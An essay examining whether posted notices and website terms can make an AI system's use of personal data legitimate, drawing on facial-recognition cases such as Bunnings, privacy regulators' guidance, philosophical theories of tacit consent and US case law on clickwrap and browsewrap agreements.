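# Can posted notice make an AI system's use of personal data legitimate?

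## What does it mean to say that a notice gives consent?

Organisations that use cameras, microphones or software to gather information about people often say so on a sign, on a linked page or in an on-screen message, and then treat anyone who carries on as having agreed. The practice is older than modern AI, but it now covers systems that recognise faces, transcribe meetings and learn from what people write.

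A shopper walks into Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, past a notice that reads "video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised", according to the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026). A camera captures the shopper's face, and software compares it with a database of people the company has marked as a risk, for instance because of past crime or violence. *Bunnings determination*, a factsheet from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, records that the system did this to everyone who entered 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021, probably hundreds of thousands of people. Bunnings called the sign a "conditions of entry" notice, and has acknowledged that it did not mention facial recognition in the early days of the scanning.

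### The terms

Personal data is information that someone can link to a particular person, such as a name on an order form or footage of a recognisable customer. Some definitions are broader. *Privacy and the NII* (1995), a white paper from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also included information about a distinct group such as a household.

A biometric template is a numerical description of a face, voice or other bodily feature, which software uses to recognise a person. According to the OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for shops and similar businesses, a facial recognition system extracts the distinct features from a digital image into a template and compares it with one or more templates made earlier. The system has to process everybody, because the comparison is the only way to find out who is on the list. The OAIC counts this as collecting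 personal information even if the system deletes a non-match within milliseconds.

A posted notice is a sign, link, banner, light or announcement that tells people about a practice without asking them for an answer. People give express consent in words or by an act whose stated purpose is to agree, such as ticking a box marked "I agree". Implied consent is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct, such as entering a shop or staying on a call.

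A lawful basis is one of the grounds on which a data protection law allows an organisation to use personal data, and consent is only one of them. Legitimacy is moral justification for the use. The two differ, since a statute may permit a use that treats people badly, and a harmless use may still break a record-keeping rule. Consent matters to both because it has an unusual power to change what one person may do to another. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's name for this power, "moral magic", by which consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". An organisation that has people's consent therefore gains a great deal, which is a good reason to look closely at how it obtained that consent.

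### From a sign to a justified use

The reasoning that leads from the sign to the scanning runs like this:

1. The organisation posted a notice.
2. The person could have seen it.
3. The person carried on.
4. Therefore the person agreed.
5. Therefore the use is legitimate.

An outsider could check whether the notice was posted, whether it was visible, and how people acted. The two inferences marked by "therefore" need further premises, and most of the dispute is about whether those premises are true.

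For a posted notice to count as consent, it has to describe what the organisation actually does, because customers cannot agree to a specific practice when the wording fits several. A shopper who read "may include facial recognition" could not tell whether the store scanned faces. The OAIC now expects businesses to state positively where a face recognition system is in use, and for what purpose. Broad wording can also suggest that a business collects more than it does. West Side Spirit's *Wegmans Is Using Facial ID Technology on NYC Customers* (2026) reported that a New York supermarket was collecting "biometric identifier information", a category that can include eye scans and voiceprints as well as faces. The company replied that it collects no retinal scans or voice prints.

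The fact that people could have seen a notice doesn't show that they saw it, much less that they understood it. At a minimum, the notice must reach people before collection starts, in a place where they will look and in words they can follow. Privacy Patterns' *Informed Implicit Consent*, an entry in a catalogue of design solutions for software builders, points out that a recording light comes too late, because it becomes clear only to someone the device is already recording. The OAIC also notes that people may know a camera is filming them without knowing that software is analysing their faces. To treat people as informed because a sign was visible, one needs either evidence that people do read such signs or a fair rule that holds them to what they could have read.

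Entering a shop that has posted a sign about face scanning is very weak evidence that a customer agrees to be scanned. People usually go into a hardware store for a plain reason, such as needing a drill, and they walk in the same way whether they read the sign and approved, read it and resented it, or never noticed it. Conduct is evidence of agreement only to the extent that it is more likely when the person agrees than when they don't. The OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts* (2022), which explains the terms of the Australian Privacy Act, reaches much the same conclusion. Under this guidance, an organisation cannot infer consent simply because it gave notice, and it may not imply consent where there is reasonable doubt about what the person intended. Nor may it argue that people would probably have agreed had they known the benefits.

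Conduct can sometimes mean agreement, though. The OAIC lists circumstances that strengthen the inference that a person who didn't opt out has consented: the option was prominent and easy to use, the person probably read about it, the organisation explained what would follow from doing nothing, and the consequences were not serious. When everybody knows how to refuse and can do so easily, not refusing is some evidence of agreement.

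A person can know about a practice and go along with it without consenting to it. The OAIC names four elements of consent: the person is adequately informed, acts voluntarily, gives consent that is current and specific, and has the capacity to understand and communicate it. Acting voluntarily means having a genuine opportunity to refuse. In *Notice and Consent in the Age of Smart Cities* (2019), the ethicist Irina Raicu imagined a roadside billboard that read "By entering this city, you are consenting to the audio and video recording". The billboard is worded like a shop sign, and both treat going in as consent. But a shopper who dislikes the terms may be able to shop elsewhere, while a resident of the city would have to move house to avoid them.

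The last inference, from agreement to legitimacy, seems the safest, but it holds only if the use stays within what the person agreed to and is the kind of thing that agreement can put right. Reidenberg (2015) mapped which privacy wrongs a proper notice could prevent and found that some would remain "incurable through notice". A company that collects data lawfully but protects it poorly does not fix the problem by disclosing it. A use may also be legitimate although nobody agreed to it, so a break in the chain of inferences does not show that the use is wrong.

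### Three uses of one sign

An organisation might put up the same sign to inform people, to have evidence that they agreed, or to justify what it is doing. Much confusion comes from assuming that a sign that achieves one of these purposes also achieves another.

Informing people is worthwhile whether or not they consent. Customers who know about a scanning system can ask questions, complain, correct a mistake or shop somewhere else. Australian law requires reasonable steps to notify people whatever the lawful basis for the collection, and this duty covers everyone whose face the system captures, including people whose faces produce no match. The OAIC adds that advance notice may deter some of the offenders the system is meant to catch. A sign is adequate as notice if people learn what they need to know, even if none of them has agreed to anything.

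A notice can show, at most, what a person had the chance to know. Establishing consent also requires evidence that the person agreed. The OAIC says that signage alone will generally not be enough to establish consent to facial recognition.

Saying that a notice justifies the use of data is a larger claim still, and it is where designers most easily go wrong. Privacy Patterns sensibly observes that some uses, such as security footage and fraud detection, rest on legitimate interests. This lawful basis in European law needs no consent, but the use must be necessary and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. The catalogue then recommends a sign with the words "by entering you consent to this processing". If the legitimate interest is strong enough, those words add nothing to the justification and wrongly imply that customers have a say. Nor can they make up for an interest that is too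 weak, because the organisation is using the sign where it could not feasibly obtain each person's explicit consent.

The Bunnings case shows that consent and notice are separate questions in law. According to the OAIC, an Australian tribunal held in 2026 that the company could scan faces without consent but had failed to notify its customers properly.

### Observing people and acting on them

Some systems only observe people, by recording them, identifying them, or inferring something about them, such as their age or mood. An installation often also acts, by refusing entry, alerting staff or sending messages. At Bunnings, for example, a match with the database led to an alert, and staff could then remove the person from the store.

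People who accept that a company records information about them may not accept how it uses that information. NTIA retells the story of a woman who told a telephone salesman that she made few out-of-town calls. He replied that he could see from her phone records that she often called Newark, Delaware, and Stamford, Connecticut. She said she was "shocked, scared, and paranoid". A telephone company has to keep some record of calls to send a bill, and few customers would object to that, but she was alarmed that someone had used the record on her.

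When staff act on a false match, a guard may also confront an innocent customer, whereas in a system that only compares faces and discards them, the mistake is just a wrong entry in a computer. Human checking of matches reduces that risk, as the OAIC accepts it did at Bunnings, but a customer who was unconcerned by a notice about "video surveillance" had no reason to consider it. A notice that covers only the cameras therefore omits the part most likely to affect customers. Australian law will close part of this gap from 10 December 2026, when an organisation's privacy policy must describe its use of computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. This is again a duty to inform, and reading the policy does not amount to agreeing to the decision.

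### How notice and choice became the American approach

In *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems urged the US government to enact a code of fair information practice for computerised records. The code's principles went well beyond disclosure. One was that people should be able to stop information given for one purpose from being passed to others for an unrelated purpose.

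By the mid-1990s the emphasis had moved towards agreements between companies and customers. NTIA proposed a framework with two elements, "provider notice and customer consent". A company would need affirmative consent to use sensitive information. For everything else tacit consent would be enough, so the company could announce its plans and go ahead if the customer had not objected by a certain date. The agency thought most people would not mind secondary uses of non-sensitive data, so it was cheaper to put the burden of acting on the few who did. A Louis Harris poll gave this some support, with 52% interested in advertising matched to their interests. Yet NTIA's white paper also reports that when New York Telephone announced in 1990 that it would sell its customer listings, 800,000 customers asked to be removed from them.

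NTIA also set conditions that were often missing from later practice. It wanted notices to be conspicuous and in plain language. It held that buying one service is not tacit consent to the use of one's data for marketing another. It also said companies should not make consent to such extra uses a condition of service, because customers in a market with one dominant supplier would then have no real choice. By that standard, a take-it-or-leave-it notice does not secure consent to anything beyond what the service requires.

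The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied the idea to websites in *Privacy Online*, a report to Congress (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998). The report set out five principles (notice, choice, access, security and enforcement) and called notice the most fundamental, because people cannot make an informed decision without it. It said a website could give notice "easily" by posting a description of its practices, provided that the description was prominent, unavoidable and understandable. The FTC surveyed more than 1,400 sites and found that over 85% collected personal information. In the random sample of commercial sites, only 14% gave any notice and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

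Because so few sites posted privacy notices, getting companies to post them became the goal. As Solove observes, the FTC made these notices enforceable by treating a broken promise in one as a deceptive trade practice. This power holds a company to what its notice says, but it doesn't establish that the reader agreed to it. In 1999, Congress wrote the model into law for financial institutions, which must send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing.

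Sites were slower to adopt the other principles. FTC (1999) reported that 10% of the sites in one survey, and 22% in another, followed all four substantive principles. FTC (2000) concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked for legislation, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law in response. *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006) blamed regulators for putting the principles into practice mainly as notice and choice. This left the arrangement Solove describes, in which an organisation posts its practices and the law treats people as having consented if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out.

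### Consent as one ground among several in Europe

In October 1995, the same month that NTIA published its white paper, the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive. The directive required a ground for every use of personal data, whereas an American company could generally use data unless a specific statute forbade it. The directive listed six grounds: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept all six.

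Solove calls the European model the "express consent approach", which accurately describes what counts as consent there, since the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act and does not accept silence. The label can mislead, though, because European organisations do not always need consent. A shop that films its aisles for security will normally rely on legitimate interests, and it posts a sign at the door to inform people of the filming. For face matching, a legitimate interest alone is not enough, because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as a special category with stricter rules.

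## When can a person agree by doing something rather than by saying yes?

Philosophers have long argued over whether people consent to a government by living under it. That dispute is a good guide to posted notices, such as a shop's sign about cameras, because in both cases people carry on as usual and are then told that doing so counts as agreeing.

### What consent changes

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) describes consenting and promising as ways of creating and removing "the rights and obligations of others". Hurd's examples, quoted in *Consent and Consent Theater* (Weingarden, 2025), include consent turning a trespass into a dinner party, a battery into a handshake, and an invasion of privacy into an intimate moment. The bodily movements may be the same with or without consent, but consent releases the other person from a duty to keep away.

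A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. A customer who consented to face scanning would give the shop a right to measure their face, and could not then complain that it had done so without permission. They might still have other complaints, because consent removes some barriers to an act but not necessarily all of them, as Keiser (2022) notes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*. An act can also be permissible without consent, as when somebody drives a sick child to hospital in another person's car, borrowed without asking.

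### A state of mind or an outward act

Philosophers disagree about whether people must express consent in order to give it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude and can exist without being expressed. Hurd thinks the attitude is intending that the other person do the thing, Alexander thinks it is giving up the right to complain, and Westen thinks it is acquiescing. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues instead that consent always requires some public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must communicate the consent. He writes mainly about sexual consent, where he considers a failure to protest too ambiguous to count.

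Bolinger argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that communicating consent must ordinarily be enough, even if the person did not intend to consent. The argument rests on what people need consent for. Suppose a patient asks a surgeon for an operation that would probably improve his life, though he could do without it. If consent were a hidden attitude, his signature would only be evidence of it, and a surgeon who relied on the signature might still wrong him. A conscientious surgeon might refuse to take that risk, and the patient would lose an operation he wanted. Bolinger's conclusion holds only if it is public knowledge that the act signals consent and people who do not consent can avoid the act without undue burden.

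Keiser thinks that attitudes and behaviour can each create permissions, depending on the situation. A shop that relies on a sign has trouble showing consent under either theory. If consent is an attitude, customers who noticed the sign and didn't mind may have consented, but those who never saw it have usually formed no attitude to the scanning, and the shop cannot tell the two groups apart. If consent is an act, walking through the door has to communicate something about scanning, and at present it mostly communicates that the person wants to buy something. The second theory at least gives the shop a standard it could try to meet, so it is the better basis for arguing that consent was implied.

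### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, held that only a person's own consent could subject them to a government. Few people had ever consented in words, so he counted conduct as well. Anyone who has "any Possession, or Enjoyment" of any part of a country gives tacit consent to its government, and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This includes owning land, lodging somewhere for a week, and "barely travelling freely on the Highway".

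A "conditions of entry" sign follows the same pattern, in which whoever uses a place accepts the terms that come with it. But Locke limited how long the obligation lasts. The obligation that comes with holding land "begins and ends with the Enjoyment", and a guest in another man's household has to follow its rules only while staying there. If the same limit applied in a shop, consent given by walking in would end when the customer left. A company that wanted to keep the footage or the biometric template would then need some other justification.

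David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying, Hume argued, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Hume also objected that, however easy it is to leave, implied consent is possible only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and people born under a government generally believe that they owe it obedience whatever they choose. The truest case of tacit consent he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws.

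Simmons thinks Locke confused consenting with doing something that creates similar obligations. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because they are taking advantage of an arrangement that depends on such rules. People who use the roads may likewise owe the state something out of fairness or gratitude. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the arrangement is fair and cannot rely on the traveller's agreement. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke more charitably, treating tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has really consented. A shop could not rely much on that presumption if many of its customers would rebut it when asked.

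### Simmons's conditions for silence

Simmons thinks tacit consent is fairly common outside politics. In his example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change and are now obliged to attend. Their consent is "tacit" only because they expressed it by staying silent, and it binds them as fully as saying "aye" would.

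For silence to count in this way, Simmons requires that all of these conditions hold:

1. It is perfectly clear that consent is appropriate, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite period of reasonable length in which objections are invited or clearly appropriate, and the person knows how to object.
3. It is obvious, or someone has made it clear, when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy to use.
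5. The consequences of objecting are not "extremely detrimental" to the person.

The requirements about awareness and timing prevent silence from counting as consent when it comes from a misunderstanding, and the last two do the same for silence that comes from inability or fear. If a chairman accepted objections only in the form of a perfect back handspring, or always had objectors dismissed and imprisoned, he would learn nothing from a lack of objections.

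"Extremely detrimental" is a fairly permissive standard, because consent can still be valid when refusing would have some bad consequences. Simmons says a board member's nerves, or the fear of not getting a lift to the station, would not invalidate the consent, but having to resign and forfeit company benefits would. The line is somewhere between these cases, and Simmons admits he cannot draw it precisely.

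He wrote these conditions for silence and inactivity, but they also apply to walking into a shop that has posted a sign. Although walking in is an act, the shop is relying on the customer not turning back.

### A supermarket and a concert

Suppose a town has one supermarket, and the next is forty minutes away by car. A sign at the entrance reads, "We scan the face of everyone who enters and compare it with a list of banned customers. By entering you agree." A city concert hall uses the same software for the same purpose. Its booking page has an equivalent notice directly above the payment button, ending with "By buying a ticket you agree."

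Whether an action counts as consent depends partly on whether people know they are being asked for it. Shoppers who read the supermarket's sign will know about the scanning, but many come to buy groceries and do not expect to be asked for anything. Buyers at the concert hall are already deciding whether to accept an offer, and the scanning is one of its terms. The hall's case depends on putting the words where buyers will look, since a sentence at the bottom of a linked page would leave them no better informed than the shoppers.

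The time for objecting differs even more. A shopper has the few seconds between seeing the sign and reaching the camera, and there may be nobody at the door to object to. A music fan can object by not buying a ticket, and has as long as tickets are on sale to decide. The fan also knows that the time to object ends at payment, whereas the shopper doesn't know at which step the camera captures them.

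Turning round at a shop door is easy, so the supermarket may well satisfy the requirement about means. The consequences of refusing are a bigger problem. A fan who declines a ticket misses an evening of music, which is disappointing but nowhere near Simmons's limit. A shopper who turns round leaves without groceries, which is a nuisance for someone with a car and a free afternoon but may be close to going without food for a pensioner who doesn't drive. The same sign could therefore satisfy the conditions for one customer and fail them for the next, and the shop has no way to tell the two apart at the door.

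Bolinger measures the burden of avoiding an act by what a person would have to give up over a lifetime to avoid it whenever they do not consent, rather than by a single refusal. People shop for food far more regularly than they go to concerts. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried face recognition in 25 shops between February and September 2024 and scanned more than 225.9 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. New Zealand has little more than five million people, so the system must have scanned the same people many times. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) ran alongside the trial. The commissioner, Michael Webster, found the trial lawful, but said that concerns about the technology become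 "particularly critical" where people need essential services such as supermarkets, as the Rotorua Daily Post reported.

A larger sign would only make the supermarket's shoppers more aware of the cameras. To give them a real way to refuse, the supermarket would need something like an entrance without cameras, or home delivery at the same prices. The concert hall satisfies all five conditions for the person who buys the ticket, much as Hume's foreigner consents by settling in a country after learning its laws. It would not satisfy them if it first mentioned the scanning on the night of the concert, when refusing would mean losing the price of the ticket and perhaps of a train journey. A friend who received the ticket as a present and never saw the booking page has not consented either.

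Even at the booking stage, the hall might do better to ask for explicit consent. Bolinger holds that people may not rely on a weak signal of consent when they could easily get a much stronger one and the harm from a mistake would be significant and fall mostly on the other person. The hall could easily add a separate box to tick.

### The case for letting owners set terms

Owners may keep strangers out, so it seems that they may also let them in on terms. Locke's guest obeys the rules of the house without signing anything, and museum visitors likewise accept a ban on flash photography. Ordinary life depends on agreement by conduct. People agree to a haircut by sitting down in a barber's chair, to an injection by holding out an arm, and to pay for a meal by ordering it, and saying "I consent" each time would be tiresome. Bolinger's theory supports this by appeal to people's interest in quick,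 informal ways of giving permission, especially where a mistake is easy to put right. On this view, a sign is an easy and open way to state the terms of a visit, and anyone who dislikes them can stay away.

Defenders of signs can also argue that customers who overlook them may still have consented. Simmons calls the idea of binding but unintentional consent "a patent absurdity", but Edward defends it in *Unintentional Consent* with the example of a board member who daydreams through the chairman's clear announcement. The others could quite naturally tell this member afterwards that anyone who did not object has consented. Edward thinks it is enough that the person is responsible for having given the sign of consent. Contract law similarly judges someone's conduct by what it would mean to a reasonable observer.

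This answer works better for boards than for shops. Board members accepted a job that includes listening to the chairman, but shoppers have no comparable duty to read posted signs. Under Bolinger's theory, people also must not rely on a signal if they have good reason to think the other person didn't intend it. If a newcomer raises her hand at an auction and the auctioneer can see that she doesn't understand the conventions, he must not record a bid. A shop is in much the same position if it has reason to believe that many customers don't read its sign.

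The argument from ownership has a deeper problem, which is that owning a building does not include owning what people bring into it. An owner can ban flash photography without anyone's consent, because the ban limits what visitors may do on the premises, but face scanning takes something from the visitor. A shop that posted "By entering you agree that we may keep your coat" would not acquire a right to anyone's coat. If customers have no right to stop strangers from measuring their faces, the shop needs no consent, and the sign merely informs people. If they do have that right, only they can give it up, and the shop has to show that they did.

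A shopkeeper might object that a face is not like a coat, since everybody in the shop can see it and staff have always been free to remember troublemakers. This objection is serious, but even if it shows that scanning needs no permission, it doesn't show that customers have given it.

### When a condition of entry is fair

An owner's conditions can still be fair or unfair, and people have more reason to accept a fair one. A condition is fairer if it protects something that the visit itself puts at risk, as when a hospital asks visitors to wash their hands. A shop that uses images of customers to look out for people who have attacked staff is similarly guarding against a risk that comes with letting the public in. But if it also required customers to let it use those images to find out which shelves they linger at, it would be using their need for groceries to obtain something unrelated.

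Theorists disagree about how far a bad alternative undermines consent. Simmons quotes the political theorist Joseph Tussman, who thought that people who call a choice involuntary because the alternative is unpleasant "confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons replies that a choice can be voluntary and still not be a sign of consent, if the consequences of refusing are bad enough. Tussman's point works well for the concert, since nobody needs to hear a particular band. It is much weaker for the supermarket, because people need food, even if those with cars can easily buy it elsewhere.

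### Knowing and accepting

Passengers who know that pickpockets work on a railway line do not consent to theft by boarding a train. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a park where everyone gets notice that visitors must follow certain rules. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that people typically enter to enjoy the park, without intending to take on an obligation. The rules may still apply to them, but for some reason other than consent.

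People can consent to things they dislike. Simmons distinguishes consenting from approving, and holds that whether a person approves doesn't affect what they have agreed to. A concertgoer who reads about the scanning, grumbles and buys the ticket has therefore still consented, as long as they had a fair chance to refuse.

Weingarden, a privacy officer at Tufts University, distinguishes waiver from forfeiture. People waive a right when they know they have it and deliberately give it up. They can forfeit a right without knowing or intending it, for example by missing a deadline. In Weingarden's view, a company that gives notice and assumes consent from everyone who fails to opt out is relying on something closer to forfeiture. A legislature might have good reasons to impose a forfeiture, but a business that posts a sign has no authority of its own to do so.

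One way to tell whether customers accept being scanned or merely know about it is to ask what would happen if one of them said no. Suppose a shopper tells the guard, "I don't agree to be scanned", and then walks in. On Bolinger's account, the shopper has cancelled whatever walking in would otherwise have communicated. If the guard offers an entrance without cameras, or asks the shopper to leave before the system captures anything, the shop is treating permission as necessary. If the system scans the shopper anyway, the shop was never relying on consent.

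Posting more signs may not solve the problem. If every supermarket put up the same notice, customers might all learn that shops treat entry as agreement, which would meet Bolinger's requirement of public knowledge. But the requirement that people can avoid giving the signal without undue burden would be harder to meet, because every supermarket would scan its customers.

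## When do courts treat posted website terms as accepted?

A company that relies on terms posted on its website has to show that users agreed to them by continuing. American courts have ruled on software and website terms since the 1990s, and they now examine the wording, colours and even the blank space on a page to decide whether a customer agreed.

In most of the cases, a customer sues and the company asks the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it instead of a judge. The company relies on a clause in its online terms, which often also stops customers from suing together as a class. The customer replies that they never agreed to any terms, and the company has to prove under ordinary state contract law that they did.

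### What the user sees and does

A browsewrap site links to its terms, typically through a "Terms of Use" link at the foot of the page, and doesn't require the user to do anything about them. Under those terms, anyone who uses the site accepts them. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press a button that says "I agree" before going any further. A sign-in wrap uses a button that the user needs to press anyway, such as "Continue" or "Place order", with a notice nearby that pressing it means accepting the linked terms.

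In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, said that courts consistently refuse to enforce browsewraps and routinely enforce clickwraps. Courts enforce some sign-in wraps and not others, so most of the recent litigation is about them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the taxonomy "trash" because the judges chose a label for ClassPass's website and then applied the usual principles of contract law. The labels are still useful for describing what a user did, even if they don't decide the case.

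### From boxed software to the "Continue" button

The "wrap" in these names comes from the plastic film around boxed software. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), Zeidenberg had bought a boxed program whose licence allowed only non-commercial use, and he used it commercially. The program displayed the licence and would not let him proceed until he indicated acceptance. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that he had agreed by using the software after he had a chance to read the terms and return the product. Under this reasoning, a seller may choose which act counts as acceptance, and a buyer who performs that act has accepted.

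That would help anyone who puts up a sign reading "By entering you agree", but Zeidenberg could hardly have missed the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, considered the case of users who could easily have missed them. Netscape's page offered a free program called SmartDownload, with a "Download" button near the bottom of the first screen. Users had to scroll past the button to see a request to "review and agree to" the licence, and the licence itself was two clicks beyond that. With its browser, by contrast, Netscape had shown the full licence and refused to install the program until the user clicked "Yes".

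The court held that the users had accepted the browser's licence but not SmartDownload's. Clicking "Download" does not communicate assent to terms unless the offer makes clear that it will, and a reasonably prudent person would not have known there were terms below the button. Users may have noticed from the scroll bar that the page continued, but they had no reason to think the rest contained a contract.

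Two years later, in Register.com v. Verio, the same court enforced terms against a user who knew about them. Register.com, a company that registers website addresses, displayed its conditions only after each search of its customer records. Verio, a competitor, ran automated searches every day to find sales leads and admitted it knew the conditions. The court held that Verio could not keep taking data offered on those conditions and then deny that it had accepted them.

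Ordinary shoppers seldom have that kind of knowledge. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the bookseller's website had a terms link at the bottom left of every page. Kevin Nguyen ordered two tablets, and the company cancelled the order the next day, as JD Supra recounts. He had not clicked anything to accept the terms. According to Justia's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), the court ruled that even a conspicuous link on every page is not enough if the site gives no other notice and doesn't prompt the user to do anything. Willamette Law Online's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble, Inc* (2014) adds that, without proof that the user actually knew the terms, the general test is whether the site's content and design would have alerted a "reasonably prudent user" to them.

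Uber's app met that standard in Meyer v. Uber (2017). Its registration process included the words "By creating an Uber account, you agree to", followed by links to the terms of service and privacy policy in blue, underlined text. The Second Circuit held that this formed a contract. Users did not have to tick a box, but they could see from the sentence that creating an account counted as agreeing, and the formatting made the links recognizable.

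In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that website visitors had not accepted the posted terms. The websites offered free samples and gift cards to people who supplied contact details, which the operator then used for marketing. One visitor, Stephanie Hernandez, saw a box with her zip code above a large green button that read "This is correct, Continue!" Tiny grey text between them began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", and its links were underlined but in the same grey. The judges called the notice "the antithesis of conspicuous". They also held that the click would not have bound her even if she had seen the notice, because nothing told her that pressing "Continue" meant agreeing. They said the company could have fixed this second problem by writing "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions."

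### The two-part test

*Berman* also set out the test that the Ninth Circuit now uses when a company cannot show that the user actually knew about the agreement. Terms bind the user only if:

1. the website provides reasonably conspicuous notice of them; and
2. the user takes some action, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously shows assent to them.

The National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) finds the same rule in recent decisions from four federal appeals courts and the California state courts. The user must have reasonable notice of the terms and must clearly agree to them. To assess notice, judges look at the page's design and the kind of transaction. Someone opening an account that will last for years has more reason to look for terms than someone claiming a one-off discount. For agreement, the Ninth Circuit requires the page to state which action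 will count as acceptance, and the wider context cannot replace that statement.

Katherine Chabolla's case depended on both parts. In January 2020 she bought a trial month of gym classes from ClassPass for $39, which would renew at $79 a month. The company paused its charges when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued after the charges resumed. She had gone through three screens that mentioned the terms. The first had a field for her email address above a "Continue" button, and a sentence stating that clicking the button meant agreeing to the terms. But that sentence was in small grey type below a separate button for signing up with Facebook, so a customer using her email address had no reason to read that far.

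The second and third screens put the sentence where she had to pass it, but worded it badly. One stated that she agreed "by signing up", but its only button was labelled "Continue". The other read "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" above a button marked "Redeem now", just below a question about gift cards, so a customer might have thought she was redeeming a gift card. ClassPass asked the judges to consider the three screens together. Two of the three judges refused because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". They also found it odd that a website advertising "no commitments" would contain a binding commitment to arbitrate.

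The Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) seven weeks later. Customers had paid JustAnswer $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, and the terms enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company had redesigned its payment page over time, so the court could compare versions. One customer saw small grey text on a grey background, some distance from the "Start my trial" button. Another saw text with better contrast, but it was still small and not next to the button. The court held that neither page gave adequate notice.

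Three more customers were shown a sentence beginning "I agree" beside a box that the company had already ticked, and then pressed "Connect now". The court didn't need to decide whether they would have noticed the sentence, because the company never explained on the page that pressing "Connect now" meant agreeing. The court added that the result might have been different if customers had ticked the box themselves.

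Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the *Godun* opinion, also wrote separately to argue that the precedents he had just applied were wrong. He pointed out that traditional contract law depends on what one party could reasonably infer from the other's words and acts, and doesn't require anything to be spelled out. In his view, the Ninth Circuit had come very close to demanding "magic words" by insisting on a "by clicking" clause. The Second Circuit accepted an "I agree" sentence without such a clause in 2023, so a screen that fails in the Ninth Circuit might be enough in the Second.

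### SimpliSafe's order page and forms

Travis Schlueter-Beckner and Zach Babka bought home security equipment on SimpliSafe's website, then signed up for a trial of its alarm-monitoring service. When they sued, the company argued that they had accepted its terms at both stages. The Ninth Circuit examined each page separately in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling of 31 August that does not set precedent.

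The order page had two columns, each with a "Place order" button and a notice about terms. SimpliSafe complained that the lower court had considered only the notice at the bottom left, but the appeals judges thought this made no difference. Everything the customer had to fill in was on the left, as on the earlier shipping page, so the design led people to the left-hand button. SimpliSafe had no evidence that either man must have used the right-hand button or read the notice beside it. If the notice on the left was inadequate, the company could not prove its case by pointing to a better one that the men might never have seen.

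The notice on the left was inadequate. Significant white space separated it from "Place order". The lettering on the button looked about twice as large as the notice's grey text and stood out more from the background. Directly above the notice, a warning that the site would save the customer's credit card details appeared in larger, italic, navy type, so SimpliSafe evidently knew how to make a sentence noticeable but had not done so for the terms. Underlining the links did not make the notice adequate. The notice would still have been inadequate if the customers had expected a continuing relationship with the company, because that expectation makes people more watchful but doesn't make a badly designed page easy to read.

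The first two forms for the monitoring trial failed for different reasons. They referred to "SimpliSafe Terms and Consent to Communicate, for Notifications and Alerts". Since this wording appeared only where the company asked for contact details, a reasonable customer would think it was about messages. The forms also stated that customers agreed "by submitting this number", but the button read "Next". The judges thought a customer could easily believe the number was not "submitted" until the end of the process.

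SimpliSafe showed a third form, for its monitoring terms of service, only to Schlueter-Beckner, and both sides accepted that it formed a contract. Those terms incorporated the rules of the American Arbitration Association, under which the arbitrator decides which disputes belong in arbitration. The court therefore sent all his claims to arbitration and left any argument about scope to the arbitrator, even though users had to take several steps to reach the relevant rule. Babka had not seen the third form, and he had not agreed to arbitrate by placing his order or filling in the other two forms.

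### A box and an "Agree" button

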